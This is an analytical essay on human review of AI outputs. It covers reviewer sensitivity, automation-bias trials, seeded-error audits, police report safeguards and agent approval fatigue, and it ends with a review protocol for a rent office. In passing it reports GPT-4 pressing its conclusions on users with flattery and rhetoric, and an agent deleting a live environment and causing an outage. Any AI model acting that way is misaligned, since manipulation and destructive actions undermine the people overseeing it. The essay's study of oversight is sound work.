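*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying reviewers with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their criterion, which is how readily they object.

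### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a reviewer feels some amount of suspicion about each draft. Suspicion averages 0 for sound drafts and 2 for faulty ones, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Some sound drafts therefore look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The distance between the two averages, here 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity, *d′*. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects.

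With a criterion of 1, this reviewer catches 84 per cent of faulty drafts and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of sound ones. With a criterion of 2, they catch only 50 per cent, but false alarms fall to about 2 per cent. Telling staff to be more careful may only lead them to lower their criterion, so that they catch more errors but also reject more good work. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, staff need higher sensitivity, which usually takes more knowledge or better evidence. A reviewer who overrides one recommendation in ten at random has a sensitivity of zero.

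### Why rare errors get through

The best criterion depends on how common errors are. If half of all drafts are faulty, a slightly odd one deserves an objection. If only one in a hundred is faulty, a slightly odd draft is still probably sound, because there are so many more sound drafts that could look odd. Where *p* is the share of drafts that are faulty, the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes in total is

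*d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ÷ *d′*.

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts and the same reviewer, with a sensitivity of 2.

| Faulty drafts | Best criterion | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 84% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46 | 54 | 16 | 46% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 9 | Fewer than 1 | 10% |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows, but the catch rate falls from 84 to 10 per cent. With the criterion kept at 1.0 in the last row, the reviewer would catch eight of the ten faulty drafts but raise 157 false alarms. Fewer faulty drafts get through in the last row than in the others, so a better tool still helps, though it leaves the reviewer contributing very little.

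The formula gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion in the last row goes back to 1.0. But false alarms take up reviewers' own time and lead to awkward conversations, while somebody else usually bears the harm of a missed error. Real reviewers also won't follow the formula exactly. To follow it at all, they would need to know how often the system is wrong, and often they know only what its supplier told them.

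### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI becomes less accurate than its supplier claimed. Their 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

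Half the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they see the AI's recommendation. The researchers expected it to help participants reject bad advice.

Across both groups, average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. In the last ten, participants who gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice scored 52 per cent, while the others scored 65 per cent. The first group's initial answers had not become reliably less accurate, so its members were changing right answers to wrong ones. From the second set of ten onwards, participants who had seen the AI's advice did worse than people judging unaided.

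With 24 people in each group, the gap between 52 and 65 per cent is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the groups hardly differed over the whole experiment. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

Giving up a right answer was partly a reasonable response to the advertised accuracy. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and if their errors are independent the odds in favour of the AI are

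(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1.

The physician should switch. But if the AI is really right only half the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in the physician's favour, and the physician should not switch. Participants got no feedback on which of their answers had been right, so they had little evidence to weigh against the 96 per cent figure. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, but so did their confidence in their own answers.

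In a clinic, physicians would have more to go on, such as the patient's colour and blood pressure, but they would also be interrupted. A real fault might lower accuracy from 96 to 90 per cent, which is much harder to notice than a fall to zero. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

### Experience and training

Experience made no difference to the heart-sound results, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which it did. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

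| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, novice and veteran readers performed about equally well. Experience mattered only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers were right less than half the time.

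Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to the summary service NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

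Physicians whose AI advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who got unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. There was also no untrained group, so training may have reduced the loss, but it did not prevent it.

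### Overriding for the wrong reasons

People can also reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Members of the public had played the applicants beforehand, doing timed addition and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

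Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both kinds equally often. Without AI, their choices favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no such preference, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women.

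The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In signal detection terms, the professionals objected readily but could not or did not distinguish bad advice from good. Even so, the AI's small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the overall gender bias.

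In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and clearer guidance on when to override. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment's pay rules encouraged this because the generic AI predicted more accurately. Some professionals may therefore have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway. Participants earned about six euros or less on average and faced no risk of a lawsuit, so the stakes were much lower than in a real bank. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that people will correct a biased tool once they are warned about it.

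### Evidence from outside the model

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed all 4,339 of the employees' prompts. When employees questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first defended it with more statistics. When they questioned it further, GPT-4 apologised and flattered them but repeated its conclusion, then used a widening mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport.

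*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were probably the ones who tried to check the model's answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may back down more easily when challenged. Their justifications still wouldn't be good evidence, because a model that has misread a sales figure will probably rely on the same misreading when it defends its recommendation.

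Explanations from the system that produced the advice have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Sources that the reviewer can read are more useful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 answers, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

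Like the heart-sound group that did badly, these physicians made their own judgment first. But their AI was far more reliable, and they had something to check its advice against.

The passages also made bad advice more persuasive. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small. The physicians rated the passages themselves, so some may have rated a passage as supportive because they already doubted their own answer. Still, the result shows why a citation that only looks relevant can be worse than no citation.

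A warning about the particular case may help more than a general accuracy figure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a physician can't use an average to judge which of the six recommendations to doubt. It would be less useful if the three rating models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT-5.1.

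### Errors that leave no mark

A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can look exactly like the note of a patient who has none, so a doctor who sees only the note has almost no way to detect the omission. Being more suspicious won't help, because the doctor has equal reason to doubt both notes.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which omissions (3.45 per cent) were more common than hallucinations (1.47 per cent). The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of what people said and the second is a share of what the software wrote. The paper suggests that clinicians are also less likely to notice omissions than visible mistakes. This is plausible, but it is an inference rather than a measurement of how often clinicians catch each kind of error.

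One comparison indicates how much clinicians may overlook in notes. In a preprint discussed in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes, Bergman and colleagues (2026) evaluated one company's product on 385 simulated consultations. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 per cent of its notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent.

If the automated reviewer was right every time and the clinicians found no errors that it missed, the clinicians caught about one faulty note in four. But the automated reviewer may have flagged more notes because it objected to things that clinicians consider acceptable, not because it was better at detecting errors. In the scribe study, a change of instructions alone could multiply the number of errors a model upheld. All of the preprint's authors work for the company that makes the product.

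Those clinicians were looking for errors. A doctor who signs notes between appointments may find fewer, although one who was in the room can remember what the patient said. Fox and colleagues say future work should measure which errors clinicians catch when they sign notes at a realistic speed.

### Can adding a person lower accuracy?

Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1 reverses every answer that looks wrong. The reviewer corrects eight errors but spoils 157 right answers, so accuracy falls from 99 to 84 per cent. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the reviewer has to become more selective to keep review from lowering accuracy.

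*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes an August JAMA essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, putting a physician in charge of correcting it will probably make care worse. Their reasons include loss of skill and algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it.

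The essay draws on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance. The experiments predate the current generation of models, but later studies with language models and more realistic medical cases have mostly found the same result. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 and by Everett and colleagues in 2026, which are in the first three rows below.

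| Task | Did people with AI beat people without it? | Did they beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | No significant difference | No |
| Managing patients' care with GPT-4 | Yes, but they took longer | No |
| Diagnosis with AI as a first or second opinion | Yes | No |
| Dermatology questions | Yes, 83% against 71% | Probably not |
| Heart sounds, when the AI was right 60% of the time or less | No | Yes |
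| Hiring and lending | No, judged by earnings | No |

The entry for dermatology is an estimate. The AI alone was right on 87.5 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, somewhat more often than the physicians who used it. None of the six rows shows people with AI beating both people alone and the AI alone.

Opponents of the essay can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. It counts a needless extra test and a fatal missed diagnosis as one mistake each, though preventing one such missed diagnosis may justify several needless tests. An average measured while the system is working also doesn't show how much reviewers help when it fails. In the heart-sound trial, people made the AI's results worse while it was 90 per cent accurate and better once it had failed. When the AI was wrong about all ten recordings, people rejected only 58 per cent of its recommendations,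 which was poor protection but better than relying on the AI alone.

The evidence for AI's superiority comes mostly from simulated cases. In one of the essay's examples, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who were working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The authors acknowledge that the evidence relies on simulations and that physicians still match or beat AI on some problems, including cases with unusual features. Two of them also have a stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

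The most important reply to the essay's argument is that a reviewer may know things the AI doesn't. Experiments usually give the person and the AI the same written case, so the person can contribute only a second opinion on the same facts. A physician at the bedside may see that the patient is grey and sweating, or know that the patient never takes their tablets. The essay's argument is strong against reviewers who second-guess a better system using the same information, but much weaker against those who object mainly because of information the system lacks.

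### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to keep the skills they use to check AI outputs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their observational study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

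The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The comparison covered only about three months on either side, and that is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point one out, and practice without it might reverse that habit.

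The study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they checked an AI. But a doctor who no longer spots adenomas unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misses one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that having physicians judge first may preserve their skills while slowing diagnosis, even though it didn't improve their answers, but forty recordings were too few to test whether it preserves skills.

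## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Besides skill, reviewers need a draft they can still change, evidence to check it against, enough time, and permission to reject it. A doctor who can still spot an adenoma unaided, for example, can't stop a wrong report that has already reached the patient. Researchers have tested some ways of meeting these needs. For others, the best evidence is a case in which a reviewer lacked one of these things.

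### Before release, with the sources alongside

Review has to happen before release, and the released text has to be the version the reviewer approved. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft anyway. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, wants each approval tied to a specific version. Software can do this cheaply, without depending on anyone paying attention, by locking the text at sign-off, cancelling the approval if anyone edits it, and releasing only the approved version.

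Some text can also get past a release point without sign-off. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, officers must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report before they copy the whole draft. But they can copy passages of up to 250 characters without signing, until they have copied half the draft. In a 2,500-character draft, that allows five passages of that length, any of which could contain an invented threat.

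Reviewers also need the evidence in front of them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking should therefore be quick, for example by letting the reviewer click on a sentence to see the passage it came from. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because one that only looks relevant can make bad advice more persuasive, as the dermatology study found.

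Reviewers should also be able to check the source behind the software's input. Draft One displays the transcript beside the draft, but by default Axon gives a new user role access to transcripts and not to the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, an officer in that role would check a misheard name against the transcript that contains the error. Hopkins describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts would not have revealed the discrepancies or the false certification.

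None of this helps the reviewer notice what the draft leaves out. A simple addition would be to list the documents in the file that the draft never cites. In Nevada, if the tool skipped a doctor's letter, the referee could find it on that list and open it.

### Judging first

A reviewer can accept an AI recommendation before thinking about the question, as often happened in the farm trial. An office can prevent this by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision.

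This is a cognitive forcing function, an idea that AI researchers took from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt habitual thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested several with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. But the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

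Newer results conflict with this. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound trial either. In the farm trial, having already taken a side gave analysts only limited protection.

The findings are still consistent on who benefits, because the psychiatric interventions failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who don't enjoy hard thinking. An office can't count on its staff enjoying hard thinking late in the day, so it shouldn't rely on judging first alone to protect its decisions.

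A provisional decision records what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the AI helped. In the dermatology study, researchers could count the answers that the AI had improved or made worse only because the physicians had answered first. Writing down a provisional decision adds only a minute or two to the review. Reading the file might take 15 minutes, but a reviewer who wants to find omissions has to read it anyway.

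### Alternatives, reasons and a second reviewer

Reviewers who look only for mistakes will miss choices that are defensible but debatable, such as measuring yield per hectare. One remedy is to show them the choices behind the recommendation and the result under each option. The farming board could then see whether its decision depended on the choice of measure. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the system broke the analysis into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

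For decisions about people, the software could instead set out the strongest case for granting a request and the strongest case for refusing it. But the same model writes both, and it may write a weak case for the outcome it didn't recommend. Two cases also take longer to read than one, and the extra time is wasted if the rules allow only one answer.

Many offices ask reviewers to give a reason only when they disagree with the AI. This makes agreement the quickest way to clear a case, even when the draft is wrong. Requiring a reason for every verdict removes that advantage. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest asking reviewers at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on, or what evidence would change their mind. The three haven't tested these questions, and the answers may just repeat the AI's arguments,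 as many did in the farm trial. It would be better to ask for something the draft doesn't supply, such as the strongest evidence against the decision and the page it is on.

A second reviewer helps only by finding errors that the first one missed. If each independently finds 60 per cent of serious errors, together they find 84 per cent. If the second sees the first one's approval and agrees with it, the two together still find 60 per cent, and the office has paid for two reviews. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't see the first verdict.

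Two reviewers may still not be independent, because they read the same draft. The second reviewer should start from the file, as the first did. Each may also leave the hard work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they used their template to document a hiring system. Telling each reviewer exactly which decision is theirs makes this less likely.

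### Enough time and the authority to stop

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak spots or making sure that borderline cases were fair. The design workshops were small and didn't compare time limits, but they show how a large workload can push reviewers towards a method they themselves consider ineffective.

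Without a caseload limit, each extra draft takes time from the others. To set a limit, the office fixes the minimum time for a case, works out how many cases its reviewers can handle, and makes the rest wait. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. But a claimant may then wait another week for money while someone else's ruling gets a proper check, and managers should count that week when they decide whether the tool saves time.

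Reviewers who find an error must be able to act on it without suffering for it. Mitchell and colleagues would not let anyone who benefits from an approval review the output, and would remove targets that reward volume. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior management, with reporting lines written into their job descriptions. These principles are sensible, but little direct evidence supports them. It also matters who does the work after an objection. In Nevada, giving the inquiry to someone other than the referee would remove one of the referee's reasons to sign.

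### Measuring a live review

An office that has set all this up still has to find out whether it works. The figure closest to hand is the override rate, which depends on three quantities: the base rate of error *b*, the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f*. It equals

*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Very different combinations can give the same result, as in these two offices with 1,000 drafts each.

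| Office | Wrong drafts | Corrected | Missed | Sound drafts wrongly changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 | 2% |

The second office sends out 180 wrong decisions, but it has the same override rate as the first office, and its manager could cite that rate as evidence that the system is good.

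Changes in how often reviewers object are more informative than the rate itself. If an office assigns cases at random and reviewers object half as often after lunch, the drop comes from the reviewers, because the afternoon's drafts are no better than the morning's. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for this kind of decline, for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and for review times that don't rise with the complexity of the case. A very short review time, such as 90 seconds for a 60-page file, shows that the reviewer didn't read the whole file. A long one doesn't show that the review was careful, because the file may have been open while the reviewer did something else.

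Measuring the catch rate directly requires placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue. The main difficulty is making them as hard to find as real ones. To check this, someone can audit a random sample of approved cases by deciding them again from the file.

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 real drafts and override 40, of which 36 were wrong. They also find 45 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 75 per cent. If the real errors were equally easy to find, there were 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 of them, and reviewers missed 12. But an audit of 200 of the 960 approved drafts finds ten wrong, which suggests that reviewers missed about 48. On that estimate, they caught 36 of 84 real errors, or 43 per cent. The seeded errors were easier to find than the real ones, so without the audit the office would have overestimated its reviewers' catch rate.

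Both methods take staff time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then learn to look for the planted mistakes and neglect the rest.

### Squirrels in police reports

Axon sells a version of this test. If a police department turns the feature on, Draft One inserts obvious errors into the officer's draft. One of Axon's examples says that an international spy network "was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels". The officer can't copy or submit the report until the errors are gone.

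Departments seem reluctant to turn the setting on. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), the ACLU quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." Axon's guide says that some organisations have turned it on, but doesn't say how many. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers documents showing that agencies had turned off other optional safeguards, including tools that indicate which reports AI wrote. Mandatory settings can also fail. The EFF found that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the guardrails against submitting unread reports.

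The squirrels show whether an officer has looked at the text, but an officer can find them without watching any footage. Real errors are more like one described in Police1's *Automated report writing*, in which an AI-assisted report in King County, Washington, mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. As a result, an officer ended up on the Brady list, which prosecutors use to track police whose credibility is in doubt. Only someone who compared the report with the footage, or remembered who was there, would have noticed the error.

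The setting also blocks a report until the officer removes the planted errors, but it doesn't measure how well the officer reviewed the draft. An officer who misses a planted error gets an error message, then goes back and deletes the planted error. None of the audit entries that Axon lists records how many the officer missed the first time. Since December 2025, departments have been able to keep the original AI drafts if they turn that option on too, but those drafts don't include the planted errors because the software adds them later.

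Axon's other test of attention, the minimum-change rule that Canada's federal police use, is weaker. A department can set the minimum as high as 40 per cent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change.

### Agents that keep asking for approval

A police officer gets one draft per incident, but someone supervising an AI agent may get a request for permission every few minutes, to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Most of these requests would be harmless, but answering 200 a day properly, at 30 seconds each, would take an hour and 40 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

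Reviewing each request more carefully wouldn't fully solve this, because the harm may come from the requests in combination. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* discusses an agent that deleted and recreated a live computing environment to fix a specific problem, causing a thirteen-hour outage. The article points out that a record could show 47 approvals without showing what they were leading to.

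Mitchell and colleagues want designers to treat expert attention as scarce and to write down in advance what the agent may do alone, so that it asks only about steps that need human judgement. The agent would complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. Software would first check anything that doesn't need judgement. The agent wouldn't take a consequential step until a person had explicitly verified it. Employers would add breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. These proposals draw on earlier research about automation, and the paper doesn't test them on agents.

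Reviewing an agent's changes in batches reduces interruptions, but the agent has already made the changes by the time the reviewer sees them. This is fine for document edits, which can be reversed, but useless for an email to a customer. The agent needs to stop for review before any step it can't reverse, even if this holds up the batch.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a similar approach. It says people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also relax the requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. This makes sense only if the evidence of reliability doesn't come from the approvals themselves. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve quickly, and that developers may treat those approvals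 as success and train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent could then be given more freedom because its supervisor had stopped reading. Audits of what the agent did would be a safer basis for relaxing the requirements.

### A protocol for one office

Imagine a city office that uses AI to draft 80 decisions a day on applications for rent support. It has eight reviewers with five hours each for casework. A decision takes an hour to write by hand and 25 minutes to review, so each reviewer can take 12 cases and the office has 96 places a day. Eighty go to first reviews, eight to second reviews and four to seeded errors. The last four are spare, for cases that run long. (The numbers here and in the thresholds are illustrative, and a real office would set its own.)

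| Role | Task | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Decides each case and can stop any draft | Has no target for cases closed |
| Second reviewer | Decides refusals that could cost someone their home | Doesn't see the first verdict |
| Quality lead | Plants errors, audits approved cases and can halt the tool | Doesn't report to the manager responsible for the backlog |
| Tool manager | Investigates faults after an override | Doesn't approve decisions |

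A case goes through six steps.

1. The reviewer opens the application file with the draft hidden, and records a provisional decision and the fact it turns on.
2. The software reveals the draft, with the source passage beside each factual claim and a list of documents it doesn't cite.
3. The reviewer checks each claim and opens every uncited document that could affect the result.
4. The reviewer approves, changes or rejects the draft. Whichever it is, they note the strongest evidence against the decision and the page it is on.
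5. If the decision is a refusal that could lead to eviction, a second reviewer repeats the first four steps. A senior colleague settles any disagreement.
6. The reviewer signs. The software locks that version, and the mailing system can send only a locked version.

The office keeps the original draft, the provisional decision, the final text, the reasons, the names and the times. The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, and this record also includes cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. If an applicant appeals, the office can see whether an error came from the software or the reviewer, and whether the reviewer had the right answer before reading the draft.

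To seed errors, the quality lead copies closed cases, changes the names and puts one realistic mistake in each, such as using last year's income limit. The mailing system can't send these copies, so a missed error harms nobody. The team gets 80 of them over a month of 20 working days, which is enough for a rough team catch rate. Each reviewer sees only about ten, and finding nine instead of seven could easily be luck, so the office shouldn't use the results to rank its staff. The quality lead also audits four approved decisions a day, spending an hour on each.

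The quality lead halts the tool if any of these happens:

- The team misses more than 20 of the 80 seeded errors in a month.
- The month's audit of 80 approved decisions finds more than three with the wrong outcome.
- An applicant loses their home because of a wrong refusal that the tool drafted.
- The supplier changes the model, or the city changes the eligibility rules. In this case the halt lasts until the tool has passed a test on closed cases.

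A long queue isn't on the list, because writing decisions by hand would make the queue longer. The head of the office has to find more reviewers or tell applicants they will wait.

The reviews and audits take about 42 hours of staff time a day, compared with 80 hours to write every decision by hand. The saving of about 38 hours is much less than a supplier would advertise for a tool that drafts a decision in minutes. If each review took 50 minutes instead of 25, the saving would disappear and the office would need more staff to keep up.

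Halting the tool also does harm, because it delays decisions for people who need help with their rent. The reviewers could write only 40 decisions a day by hand, so the backlog would grow by 200 in a working week. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and on how long to use it while developers fix the fault. The office could limit the delay by halting only the kind of decision affected and writing the most urgent decisions first. Its managers will still want the tool back quickly, so the quality lead decides when to restart it.

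## Dividing the checking between people, samples and software

The rent office has enough staff to review all 80 of its daily drafts, and good reason to, since a wrong refusal could make someone lose their home. An organisation with thousands of drafts has to choose which ones a person reads. It can start by comparing the benefit of a review with the resources it takes.

### When a review pays for itself

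Suppose a law firm uses AI to summarise leases for a client who is buying a chain of shops. A share *p* of the summaries are wrong. A lawyer who reviews them catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, and each catch avoids a loss of *L*, so a review saves *pdL* on average. The lawyer also wrongly changes a share *f* of the sound summaries. Each of these false alarms costs *M*, so a review loses (1 − *p*)*fM* on average. The lawyer's time costs *c*. The firm should review a summary if

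*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* > *c*.

Suppose 2 per cent of the summaries are wrong, the lawyer catches 60 per cent of those, and each missed error costs £5,000. Reviewing a summary then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000, or £60. If the lawyer also spoils 1 per cent of the sound summaries, at £1,000 each, that costs an average of £9.80 per summary. Each review takes six minutes of the lawyer's time, which costs £20, so the net gain is about £30 per summary.

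If the client wants the summaries only as an index to its files, and a missed error costs £500, each review saves £6 and leaves the firm with a net loss of about £24. Even if false alarms cost nothing, £6 wouldn't pay for the lawyer's time. With the other numbers unchanged, review breaks even when a missed error costs roughly £2,500.

The result is just as sensitive to the other quantities. Each row below changes one number from the first example.

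| Change | Saved by catching errors | Lost to false alarms | Net result after £20 for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £60 | £9.80 | +£30 |
| A missed error costs £500 | £6 | £9.80 | −£24 |
| Only 0.5% of summaries are wrong | £15 | £9.95 | −£15 |
| The lawyer catches 20% of errors | £20 | £9.80 | −£10 |
| The lawyer spoils 5% of sound summaries | £60 | £49 | −£9 |

If the firm tells its lawyers to object more readily, they will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. For the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 in the earlier example, a criterion of 1 would produce so many false alarms that the firm would lose about £91 per summary. With a criterion of 2, the firm would gain about £8 per summary, even though the reviewer would catch only half of the errors.

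The loss *L* is the easiest number to get wrong, because somebody outside the organisation often bears it. Few reviews would seem worth their cost to Nevada's agency if it counted its own costs but not the claimant's rent. Some harms have no sensible price. Where an error could kill someone or make them homeless, an organisation should require a review whatever the formula shows, and use the formula only to compare ways of reviewing.

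### 10,000 summaries and 200 hours

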